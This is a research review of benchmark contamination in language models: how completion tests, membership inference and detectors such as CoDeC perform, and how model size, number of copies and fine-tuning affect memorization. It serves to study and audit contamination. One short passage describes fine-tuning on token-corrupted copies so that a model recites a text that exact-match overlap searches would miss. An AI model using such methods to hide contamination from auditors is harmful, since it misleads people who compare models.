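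Wu and colleagues tested the link with random rewards by repeating the reinforcement learning on newly generated problems made of long arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random and incorrect ones did not. The researchers concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. However, the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more ways than being new, so this experiment is weaker evidence of contamination than the completions are.

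### How often clean problems get flagged

Both models in the table finished some AIME 2025 problems when given 80% of the text. Qwen2.5 cannot have memorized them, so the test must sometimes flag clean problems. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often this happens.

He tested seven models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on MATH-500. He used 60 problems from AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 as clean controls. Three of the models could have seen the 2025 problems, but the 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so he also reported the 2026 results separately.

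Besides exact matches, Anand used ROUGE-L, a common measure of overlap between two texts based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with or without gaps. He flagged a problem if it scored at least 0.75, a cut-off similar to one in earlier work. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged when the model received the first 60% of each one.

| Model | Endings of 8 words or fewer | Endings of 25 words or more | All problems | Exact matches, all problems |
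|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2 | 3.6 | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5 | 5.5 | 22.6 | 8.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.6 | 0 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7 | 0 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5 | 0 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4 | 0 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

Every model has far more flags for short endings. These are common in MATH-500 because its problems are brief. A 60% cut leaves an ending of eight words or fewer in 36% of the problems, and an 80% cut leaves one in 73%. Depending on the model, these short endings produced 49% to 73% of all flags.

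The pattern alone does not prove that the flags are false, because a short ending is also easier to recall than a long one. The AIME controls give more direct evidence. Given 80% of each clean problem, the models reproduced the rest exactly in 8.6% of cases, from 1.7% for Qwen3-1.7B to 13.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the 2026 problems alone, the figure was 6.2%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% cut may leave only that request to complete.

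Models given 40% or 60% of the text produced no exact matches on clean problems. The ROUGE-L cut-off still flagged 2.1% of these problems when models received 60% of the text, and 13.1% when they received 80%. Wu and colleagues' main result used exact matches at 60%, so this check does not undermine it.

Smaller differences are harder to interpret. With zero matches in 60 problems, any one model's false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 8.8% on MATH-500 is above that limit, but Olmo 3's 2.2% is not. Anand pooled all seven models and got an upper limit of 0.9%, but this treats seven attempts at the same problem as independent. AIME problems also tend to be longer than those in MATH-500, so the false positive rate on MATH-500 could be higher.

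Stock phrases explain only some of the flags. "Express your answer as a common fraction" occurs 6,519 times in the training data of OLMo 2, and a model could learn it without seeing MATH-500. Anand compared each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length. He expected matches to account for at least 30% of the flags, but they accounted for 21%. He thinks most of the other flags arise because the beginning of a problem determines its end, for example when the last words repeat a quantity the problem has already defined.

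### Calibration against other model families

If the text of a problem makes its ending easy to predict, models from other developers should predict it too. Anand therefore kept a flag only if the median ROUGE-L score of models from other families on the same problem was below 0.5.

Suppose the audited model scores 0.9 on a problem and five models from other families score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The median of the five is 0.3, so the flag stays. If the five score 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.7 and the flag is removed.

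With 60% of the text given, calibration reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 14.6% to 5.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5 model. For the other five models, the share fell to between 0.6% and 1.6%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's calibrated rate stayed between 9.8% and 12.0% at all three cuts, while its uncalibrated rate rose from 13.0% to 35.8%. Predictable endings become more common as the cut moves later, so the stable rate suggests that calibration removed most of the flags they caused.

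The method can miss contamination because it also removes problems that most of the other models memorized. If a benchmark is in every developer's training data, the calibrated rate could be close to zero for all models. In this study, four of the five models used to calibrate Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came from the same developer or were derived from its base models. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3 base models also finish many MATH-500 problems. The 11.4% is therefore probably too low an estimate of what the model can recall.

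Anand recommends leaving at least 15 words for the model to complete, giving it no more than 60% of the text, and using exact matches with clean controls in a similar style. The 15-word minimum would exclude many items from a benchmark of short questions.

### Word-for-word completion of removed text

Liu and colleagues tested whether a model can complete a long passage that was not in its training data. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish when given the first half, deleted every exact copy from its training data, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model could still finish about 40% of the deleted passages.

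The deletion was incomplete, so this figure overstates the false positive rate. For every surviving passage they investigated, Liu and colleagues found near-duplicates in the training data that the exact search had missed because of small differences. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model finished only about 1%. Most of these were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, reports that many of the passages a model can finish are software licences and other boilerplate.

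For a benchmark audit, most of the 40% would be correct detections, since close variants of an item count as contamination. The experiment matters more for overlap searches, because a developer could remove all exact copies of a benchmark and still release a model that recites it. Liu and colleagues showed that someone could also do this deliberately. They took a text too new for the models to have seen, made many copies, and replaced up to half of the tokens in each with random ones. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could recite the original.

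Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, respond that completion is good evidence of training if the researcher also measures how often it happens on comparable unseen text. They gave the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model 50 tokens from each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from its training data and half from after its cutoff.

| Length of ending | Training passages completed | False positive rate |
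|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For the short endings, the false positive rate is about a quarter of the rate on training passages. For the long endings, the false positive rate comes from a single passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. In Anand's study, most of the flags came from endings about ten tokens long.

The two sets of Wikipedia passages come from different years, as in WikiMIA, so the newer ones may be harder to complete, and the actual false positive rate may be higher than 1.84%. Cooper and colleagues say that a perfect match may not exist and that researchers should describe the controls they used.

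### Contamination that completion tests miss

The same table shows that these tests detect little of what a model was trained on. All 5,000 older passages were in the training data, but the model completed fewer than 1% of the long endings.

Later training can make recall rarer still. The two R1-Distill models in Anand's study are Qwen2.5-Math models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the outputs of its own reasoning model. Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter base model completed the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. After DeepSeek's fine-tuning, the figure was 2.6%, and calibrated flag rates were between 0.2% and 3.4% for both models at all three cuts. Anand calls this consistent with a false negative but not proof of one. The fine-tuned models may still benefit from the exposure, but he did not measure this.

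Wu and colleagues' results for Qwen3 show the same drop between base models and their finished chat versions. The drop is in exact matches on MATH-500 when the models are given 60% of the text.

| Qwen3 size | Base model | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 21.8% | 5.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | 32.0% | 5.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | 43.6% | 7.4% |

The chat versions started from the base models, so they had the same exposure. An auditor who could test only the chat version would find rates not far above Llama 3.1 8B's 3.8%. Recall also rises with parameter count here, whereas CoDeC scores for Qwen2.5 generally fell as parameter count rose. The two tests could therefore rank the models in a family in opposite orders.

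Anand also compared Olmo 3's flags with the training data of its predecessor, OLMo 2, because nobody had indexed Olmo 3's own data. He searched for a 15-word passage from the middle of each of 346 MATH-500 problems and found 183 of the passages. At the 60% cut, the test flagged one of the 28 problems whose passage appeared in a large web collection, and 16 of the 163 whose passage appeared in neither of the collections he searched. The flags did not track exposure in this comparison, but it is uncertain which problems Olmo 3 saw, because its developers had removed benchmark matches from the later stages of training.

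An auditor with access to token probabilities can identify more training passages than one who only checks whether the model recites their endings. Cooper and colleagues computed the probability of each 50-token ending and flagged those above a cut-off set using passages the model had not seen. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, they flagged 2.7% of the training passages, almost four times as many as the model recited. For *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, they set the cut-off using a newer book by the same author. Passages above the cut-off covered 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% of the novel was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A text-only completion test would therefore miss most of what this model had memorized from the book.

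## How model size, training volume and later training change the trace

Training on a benchmark item lowers a model's loss on that item, but much of the drop may disappear before the model is tested for contamination. How much remains depends on how many copies of the item were in the training data, when in training they appeared, how many parameters the model has, and how much other text it trained on. Researchers study these effects by inserting known numbers of copies into the training data.

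### One benchmark in two training runs

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of about 50 tokens each, so one copy is about 50,000 tokens long. The table shows the benchmark's share of the training data, sometimes called the dose.

| Copies | Share of 100 billion tokens | Share of 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token in 2 million | 1 token in 200 million |
| 10 | 1 token in 200,000 | 1 token in 20 million |
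| 100 | 1 token in 20,000 | 1 token in 2 million |

A hundred copies of the benchmark in the larger run make up the same share of the training data as one copy in the smaller run. But the share doesn't always shrink as the corpus grows, because a developer who collects more web text may also collect more copies of the benchmark.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) directly measured how additional training data dilutes memorization. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and another on 500 billion, and inserted the same texts into both training sets, some up to 256 times. As the number of copies increased, memorization rose more slowly in the model trained on 500 billion tokens on nearly every task.

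### Changing one quantity at a time

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch. They inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, with the correct answers, at random places in the training data. Some questions appeared 4 times and others up to 144 times, and 10,000 never appeared. The score gain is the accuracy on exposed questions minus the accuracy on these unexposed ones.

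The researchers first removed near-duplicates, which they found in all the benchmarks, because an exposed question could otherwise have revealed the answer to an unexposed one.

The gain changed in a consistent direction with each quantity when the other two stayed fixed:

- **Parameters:** With 7 billion training tokens and four copies, the gain was 5 percentage points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest.
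- **Copies:** For a 350-million-parameter model trained on 7 billion tokens, the gain was 11 points with 4 copies, 25 with 12 and 51 with 144.
- **Training tokens:** For the 124-million-parameter model and 12 copies, the gain was 18 points after about 5 billion tokens. After about 37 billion, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Developers usually increase parameters and tokens together. The Chinchilla scaling law, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. The next table shows the gains in percentage points for models trained at that ratio.

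| Parameters | Accuracy on unexposed questions | Gain, 4 copies | Gain, 12 copies | Gain, 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

With 4 or 12 copies, the gain grows with model size and then levels off. With 144 copies, it shrinks as size increases, because all four models answered about 95% of these questions correctly and the larger ones would have answered more of them correctly without exposure than the smaller ones. The smaller gain therefore does not mean that the larger models memorized less.

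### How models forget

Bordt and colleagues tested how long the effect lasts by inserting all the copies between the 2.5-billion-token and 5-billion-token points in a 124-million-parameter model's training. After another 2.5 billion tokens of new text, every exposed group still had a gain. After 12.5 billion, the gain had disappeared in every group, including the one with 144 copies.

New text seems to be important for making the trace fade. When the researchers instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its loss stayed lower on the exposed questions than on the unexposed ones.

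In OLMo 7B, a much larger model, inserting four benchmarks four times each into the later part of training raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing the normal training for 13% of what remained removed 87% of that gain. Two benchmarks no longer had a significant gain, and the other two had gains of about 2 points. The gain faded in the same way in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model but over 5.9 times fewer tokens, which matches the ratio between the two models' parameter counts.

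Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate γ and the weight-decay setting λ are constant, the share of an early update that remains after T steps is

w = (1 − γλ)^T

With a learning rate of γ = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, about 5% of an early update remains after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot the questions faster than this formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues used it to estimate forgetting cautiously in models they could not retrain. They estimated that OLMo 7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates are rough because an early update also influences later ones.

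A replication in *Train Once, Answer All* supports most of these findings. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Copies of benchmark questions spread evenly over training raised scores by about 1 point for questions seen 4 times and 19 points for those seen 144 times. The gain increased with model size across models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

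But forgetting was incomplete in the replication. Questions seen 144 times early in training still had a significant gain after about 150 billion further tokens. So did questions seen only four times, but the groups in between did not. The paper suggests that the questions seen four times may have been a little easier.

### Early and late exposure

Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and varied when they inserted certain texts. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Inserting the same texts only in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading the copies over the whole run.

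Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for evenly spaced copies, but their experiment was less extreme. They inserted all copies at random and compared questions whose copies happened to fall early, late or evenly across training. Both experiments found the weakest effect for early exposure.

A benchmark question is therefore likely to leave a stronger trace if it appears in a collection of worked problems used late in training than if it appears on a web page the model processed near the start.

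### Why written answers need more copies

In a multiple-choice test, a small increase in the probability of the right option can change the model's answer, whereas a model that has to write out a solution needs to get many tokens right.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied contamination using MATH, a benchmark of competition problems whose test set has 5,000 problems and about 1.4 million tokens. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, including up to 3,162 copies of the test set.

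Scores stayed near those of clean models with up to 10 copies and jumped to their maximum at around 100. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model has almost the same size and number of training tokens as the largest model here, but it gained 11 points on multiple-choice questions from four copies. The same number of copies can therefore inflate one benchmark and leave another unchanged.

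The gains on MATH came from memorized text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models did no better than the clean ones.

A single copy of the test set lowered the loss without noticeably raising the score. Schaeffer and colleagues used the clean models to estimate the lowest loss that any amount of clean training could reach on the test set, and almost every model that had seen one copy was below this limit. The limit is extrapolated from five small models, but the direction of the effect is clear.

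They then kept the number of copies fixed and added new text, up to 16 times the original amount of training. The new text lowered the model's loss on the test set by improving its mathematics and language in general, but it also raised that loss by making the model forget the memorized solutions.

With few copies, the general improvement outweighed forgetting and the loss fell, but with many copies, forgetting was larger and the loss rose. The crossover came at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model but at only one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the advantage of contamination more readily when they train on more new text.

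The result also fits the finding that larger models memorize more. The 93-million-parameter model may have had more to forget because it had learned more from its single copy. A rising loss means the advantage is shrinking, but the model may still do better than one that never saw the test set.

### Larger models usually see more text

If larger models memorize more, they should be easier to audit. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested this with an attack far stronger than an outside auditor could run. For each tested model, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a text collection. They could then check whether the tested model's loss on a given text was more typical of reference models trained on that text or of those trained without it.

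The table shows the results for models trained once through their data, with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The first experiment showed no steady trend with model size. In the second, Hayes and colleagues trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, and the attack detected more members as the models got larger. The second experiment is better evidence about the effect of size because they repeated it 16 times with different random seeds.

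Training settings may explain some of the irregularity in the table. In another experiment, the 140-million-parameter model had an AUROC of only 0.573 after one pass through the same amount of data. Hayes and colleagues think a different learning rate caused this. If so, the learning rate, which developers of closed models rarely disclose, can change detectability about as much as a several-fold change in model size.

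Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which a model can only memorize. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Dividing a model's total capacity by its number of training tokens gives a rough average of how much it could store about each token. This average rises with model size and falls with training volume.

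| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Capacity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model trained on the Chinchilla amount | – | 20 | 0.18 bits |
| Largest K2-Horizon model (375 billion parameters) | 15.1 trillion | 40 | 0.09 bits |
| Llama 3 70B | 15 trillion | 214 | 0.017 bits |
| OLMo 7B | 2.46 trillion | 351 | 0.010 bits |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.0019 bits |
| K2-Horizon 7B | 22 trillion | 3,143 | 0.0011 bits |

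These figures are upper limits because a model also needs capacity for general patterns. They are also averages, and a model stores more about texts it sees repeatedly. The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models far smaller than those in the table.

Still, the calculation reconciles the findings. When tokens grow in proportion to parameters, capacity per token stays the same, so there is no reason to expect larger models to be easier to audit. This is why Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly constant detection rates. When two models train on the same amount of text, the larger one can keep more of it. Llama 3 70B, for example, has almost nine times as much capacity per token as Llama 3 8B. In a family like this, a CoDeC score that falls with size probably doesn't mean that the larger models retained less.

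Many recent models, especially small ones, train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average text was included. Their prediction is for average texts, so it does not cover a benchmark question that appears many times or late in training.

### Detectable exposure and higher scores

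The Hubble models allow a fair test of detection because Wei and colleagues chose at random which questions to insert and how often. The next table shows AUROCs for MMLU questions in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The non-members are MMLU questions they did not insert.

| Test | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 |
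| zlib ratio | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.993 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.580 | 0.731 | 0.943 | 0.994 |

One copy in the training data is almost undetectable from a single question's score, but a test that pools many questions could detect it. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a difference of about 0.29 standard deviations between the mean scores of exposed and unexposed questions. With 200 questions in each group, the expected t-statistic is about 2.9, which would usually be significant. An outside auditor would need an equally well-matched comparison set to get this result.

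Training on test data can leave a detectable trace without raising the benchmark score. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions failed to answer the original versions. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, models that had seen questions in one format did worse on the same questions in another format than on questions they had never seen.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and recall. Of the 1,000 texts that their attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. The model was very unlikely to reproduce any of them. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest one.

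A contaminated model's score also depends on how it chooses tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues' contaminated models did best when they always chose the most likely next token. When the models instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, scores at 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of clean models. The models still contained the memorized solutions, and a test based on token probabilities could have found them.

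The opposite case, a higher score with little detectable trace, is more worrying for people who compare models. This happened in Sander and colleagues' watermarking experiment. Wei and colleagues found that one copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks when the models had trained on 100 billion tokens.

Small gains from contamination are hard to measure even with a clean model for comparison. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compared the larger Hubble model with its twin, which had the same training except for the inserted texts. Their average accuracy differed by 2.2 points on questions that neither model had seen. Researchers who test only one model of each kind could mistake such a difference for a gain from contamination, or miss a real gain of the same size.

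### Fine-tuning can bring the gain back

A score gain that disappears during training may return later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four existing Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on another 25 billion tokens each. They trained each model once with clean data and once with five copies of two test sets, GSM8K and the programming benchmark MBPP, inserted near the beginning.

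The contaminated models' scores rose sharply after the exposure, but by the end of this training they were about level with the clean models'. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on the benchmarks' public training questions, using either supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions or reinforcement learning. This later training contained no test questions, but the gap returned. In nearly every case they report, the contaminated model led by more than 2 points, and the largest gap was about 4.

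The individual gaps are uncertain. If both models solve about half of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the paper's method gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points for the difference. A paired comparison might give a smaller margin because the models answered the same problems, but the paper's margin leaves out variation between training runs. The best evidence that the gap is real is that it reappeared across two model families and two kinds of task.

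Kocyigit and Yildirim also tested the contaminated models on similar benchmarks that had not been in the added data, to see whether the models had become more capable. After supervised fine-tuning, the models had an advantage only on the exposed benchmarks, so their scores there were inflated. After reinforcement learning, they also had an advantage, though a smaller one, on the other benchmarks, so some of the gain may have been real skill. In mathematics, the gain specific to the exposed benchmark grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning but shrank with model size after reinforcement learning.

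Schaeffer and colleagues seem to have found the opposite for supervised fine-tuning. When their models had seen more than 10 copies of the MATH test set, fine-tuning on the training problems raised the loss on the test problems. But they compared each model with itself before fine-tuning, while Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones after the same fine-tuning. A model can forget some memorized solutions and still do better on the test than a clean model. Schaeffer and colleagues' models were also much smaller, and many had seen far more copies of the test set.

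Later training can also make exposure harder to detect, as the distilled Qwen models' poor recall of MATH-500 suggested. Researchers have found that reinforcement learning after exposure can lower detectors' accuracy. But an auditor who measures only the base model's score may miss a gain that appears only after fine-tuning.

### When a missed exposure still matters

Failing to detect that a model trained on benchmark data is least likely to matter if the model saw a few copies early in a long training run and its developer did little later training on similar tasks. The score gain has then probably faded along with the signal used to detect contamination, so the published score could still be a fair measure of the model's ability, even though the audit missed the benchmark data.

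The risk is greater if the test items appeared late in training, or if the developer fine-tuned the model on the same kind of problem. The risk also depends on how people use the score. A hidden gain of 3 points hardly changes a comparison between models that score 50% and 80%, but it can reverse the order of two models 2 points apart.

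## Three detectors tested on 25 models

Much of the evidence on LLM Dataset Inference, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and CoDeC comes from the researchers who developed them. Zarzecki and colleagues ran all three in one codebase, on datasets about the size of a benchmark. They chose 25 models whose training data they could describe: four Pythia models, three OLMo 2 models, seven medical models and eleven Polish ones. The detectors gave 335 results, of which 201 (60%) were correct.

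Each dataset has a training split and a held-out split. For every model and split, the researchers tested whether the model had trained on that split. For the two inference methods, they counted a p-value below 0.1 as "trained". For CoDeC, they kept the original cut-offs of 80% and 60%. Scores between the two are inconclusive, and the study's totals count them as wrong. More than 20 of CoDeC's 144 scores fell in this range.

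### The Pile in benchmark-sized samples

Zarzecki and colleagues drew 2,000 documents from each of four Pile subsets and tested Pythia models with 0.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. LLM Dataset Inference gave no false positives. It detected the training data from three subsets at all four model sizes but missed Common Crawl each time, although Maini and colleagues had detected every subset with the 12-billion-parameter model.

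The smaller models may partly explain this, but the test was also simplified. Zarzecki and colleagues used only four of the original 52 membership scores: perplexity, the zlib ratio and two scores based on a text's least and most likely tokens. They left out scores that compare a text with altered copies of itself, a kind that had helped with Common Crawl.

CoDeC labeled all 32 combinations of model and split "trained", so it was right for the 16 in which the model had seen the split. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference detected none of those 16 and wrongly flagged the unseen Hacker News posts at all four model sizes, so it was right for 12 of the 32.

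### More text for the generator

For Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, 2,000 documents were too few to train a good generator. A classifier using only the text distinguished real endings from synthetic ones with an AUROC of about 0.88. Zarzecki and colleagues then repeated the test with synthetic text that Zhao and colleagues had released. The generators that produced this text were trained on nearly the full subsets. The AUROCs in this table are for the seen splits, with eight results per subset.

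| Pile subset | Text-only AUROC, small sample | Correct | Text-only AUROC, nearly full corpus | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.880 | 4 | 0.548 | 4 |
| Europarl | 0.895 | 4 | 0.509 | 7 |
| Hacker News | 0.899 | 0 | 0.525 | 8 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.788 | 4 | 0.540 | 4 |
| Total | | 12 of 32 | | 23 of 32 |

With the better imitations, the test had no false positives and detected 7 of the 16 seen combinations. The drop in AUROC may be partly due to the length of the endings, not just the amount of text, because a longer ending gives a classifier more information. Zarzecki and colleagues generated endings of 128 tokens for the small samples, while Zhao and colleagues cut snippets of at most 64 tokens in half.

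Another run in the study's appendix, which also used generators trained on nearly the full corpora, was less encouraging. It used an extended set of membership scores and six Pile subsets, five of them new. At a threshold of p < 0.1, the test detected 9 of the 24 seen combinations and falsely flagged 9 of the 24 unseen ones. On the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it flagged the same four subsets whether or not the model had trained on the text. Zhao and colleagues had discarded a different share of outliers for each model size, whereas Zarzecki and colleagues describe a single setting. This difference could explain some of the errors.

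### OLMo 2 and the GSM8K training questions

The OLMo 2 models are closer to what auditors usually face, because they were trained in several stages. Zarzecki and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, all of which had been trained on the GSM8K training questions. The researchers treated the GSM8K test questions as unseen, along with both splits of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test whose questions require counting or arithmetic.

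LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged the GSM8K training questions for all three models. It also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for all three, with p-values that round to zero. The method compared each training split with the test split of the same benchmark, and Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the two can differ in difficulty, style or construction. For MMLU, the reason may be simpler, because the file usually distributed as its training split consists of questions from other benchmarks. If the researchers used that file, a large difference between the splits would be expected.

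The six results are false positives only if OLMo 2 never saw these questions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report, partly supports this. The developers removed documents from FLAN, a large collection of instruction data, if at least 10% of the n-grams overlapped with any training, validation or test item from their evaluation tasks, but this step did not cover the web text. DROP's passages also come from Wikipedia, which was in the training data, so the models had probably seen some of the passages without the questions. This applies to both splits, so it would not by itself make the training split look more familiar.

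CoDeC failed in a different way. The table compares its scores for GSM8K with how many times each model processed the training questions during mid-training, a late training stage that uses selected high-quality data.

| | OLMo 2 1B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the training questions, per mid-training run | 1 | 1 | 2 or 4 |
| CoDeC score, training questions | 87% | 55% | 18% |
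| CoDeC score, unseen test questions | 86% | 91% | 75% |

The developers of the 13-billion-parameter model averaged the results of three runs with two passes and one run with four passes. The mid-training data for every size also contained GSM8K training questions that had been reworded or had their numbers changed. The developers then used the original questions again in reinforcement learning, with an extra round for the 13-billion-parameter model. The model with the most exposure therefore had the lowest score, far below the 60% cut-off.

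The trace itself did not get weaker. In the matched GSM8K test by Shi and colleagues, which used the same instruction-tuned family, the zlib ratio's AUROC rose from 0.89 at 7 billion parameters to 0.99 at 32 billion. Their ReCaLL results suggest what went wrong. ReCaLL is based on the assumption that putting unseen text before an item disturbs the model's predictions more if the model trained on that item. On GSM8K this effect was almost completely reversed, with an AUROC of only 0.10. Shi and colleagues explain that the problems' format is so rigid that the added text works as a demonstration and improves predictions on the seen items.

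CoDeC counts any such improvement as a sign that the item is unseen. If the same thing happened in Zarzecki and colleagues' test, it would explain why the training questions scored lower than the test questions at the two larger sizes. Zawalski and colleagues had found that the training questions scored higher for Qwen2.5. An auditor who has both the training and test splits therefore can't rely even on which one scores higher.

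On MMLU, DROP and Competition Math, the two splits scored within 11 percentage points of each other at every model size, although the models had also seen the Competition Math training split. The unseen DROP training split scored 86% on the smallest model, almost the same as the GSM8K questions that model had trained on. Averaged over many OLMo 2 datasets, scores were highest for sources from initial training, lower for fine-tuning data and lowest for unseen benchmarks. But scores for individual datasets overlapped too much for CoDeC to establish whether a model had seen a particular one.

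Post-Hoc Dataset Inference did better here than on the Pile. It flagged neither MMLU nor DROP, and its p-values for the GSM8K training questions were 0.29, 0.02 and 0.01 from the smallest model to the largest. The GSM8K test split was too small to run it on. Its correct results on DROP are weak evidence, however, because all six p-values were 1.00. When the imitations were poor, the method had also given p-values of 1.00 for Europarl text that the models had trained on.

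### Medical and Polish models

For the other two groups, Zarzecki and colleagues used only LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC. The medical models had trained on questions from two medical exam datasets, MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA. LLM Dataset Inference missed the MedQA training split for all seven models. According to the main results, it detected MedMCQA for four of them, but the appendix also lists p-values that round to zero for the other three, which would make them detections. CoDeC scored all the MedMCQA training questions below 50% and was right in 11 of 28 cases overall.

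The Polish PLLuM models include five base models that had not yet been fine-tuned, which makes them a useful control. Zarzecki and colleagues tested these and six fine-tuned versions on three datasets from the later training: automatically collected instructions, manually written instructions, and preference data for the final alignment stage. The study's totals imply that only three of the eleven models had trained on the preference data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training split of that data for all eleven, each time with a p-value that rounds to zero.

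On the instruction data, the same method had the opposite problem: it detected the automatic set in only one of the six models that had trained on it, and the manual set in none. These evaluation sets were small, at about 1,600 and 1,150 examples. One Polish base model scored 95% on CoDeC for the automatic instructions, although it had not trained on them, while the chat model from the same family scored 93%.

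### What a detector that never flags anything would score

The detectors were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). A rule that always returns "not trained" would have been right in 220 (66%), because the model had not trained on the data in that many cases. These figures are calculated from the study's tables and leave out the three cases in which Post-Hoc Dataset Inference could not run.

| Group | Cases | Detectors correct | Always "not trained" correct |
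|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| OLMo 2 | 51 | 34 | 42 |
| Medical models | 56 | 29 | 28 |
| Polish models | 132 | 82 | 102 |
| Total | 335 | 201 | 220 |

LLM Dataset Inference was right in 105 of 144 cases, compared with 96 for the fixed rule. CoDeC was right in 71 of 144, compared with 96 for the rule, and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 25 of 47, compared with 28. At least nine results in the main tables, including the three for MedMCQA, do not match the values in the appendix. Correcting those nine would add four correct results and remove five, lowering the total by one.

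The fixed rule has no power at all, so its higher total doesn't make it a better audit. It shows that the share of correct results depends heavily on which cases the researchers included. LLM Dataset Inference was right for 48% of the seen splits and 85% of the unseen ones. If those two rates stayed the same, different mixes of cases would give these totals:

| Share of splits seen in training | LLM Dataset Inference correct | Always "not trained" correct |
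|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 33% (this study) | 73% | 67% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 52% | 10% |

The five Polish base models contribute 60 cases, all unseen. Without them, the detectors would be right 56% of the time and the fixed rule 58%. The 60% figure therefore can't be taken as the chance that an audit of another model is correct.

### Training splits and held-out splits

This table separates the results for LLM Dataset Inference by type of split, which is more informative than a total. Each entry is the number of flags out of the number of cases, counted from the main results.

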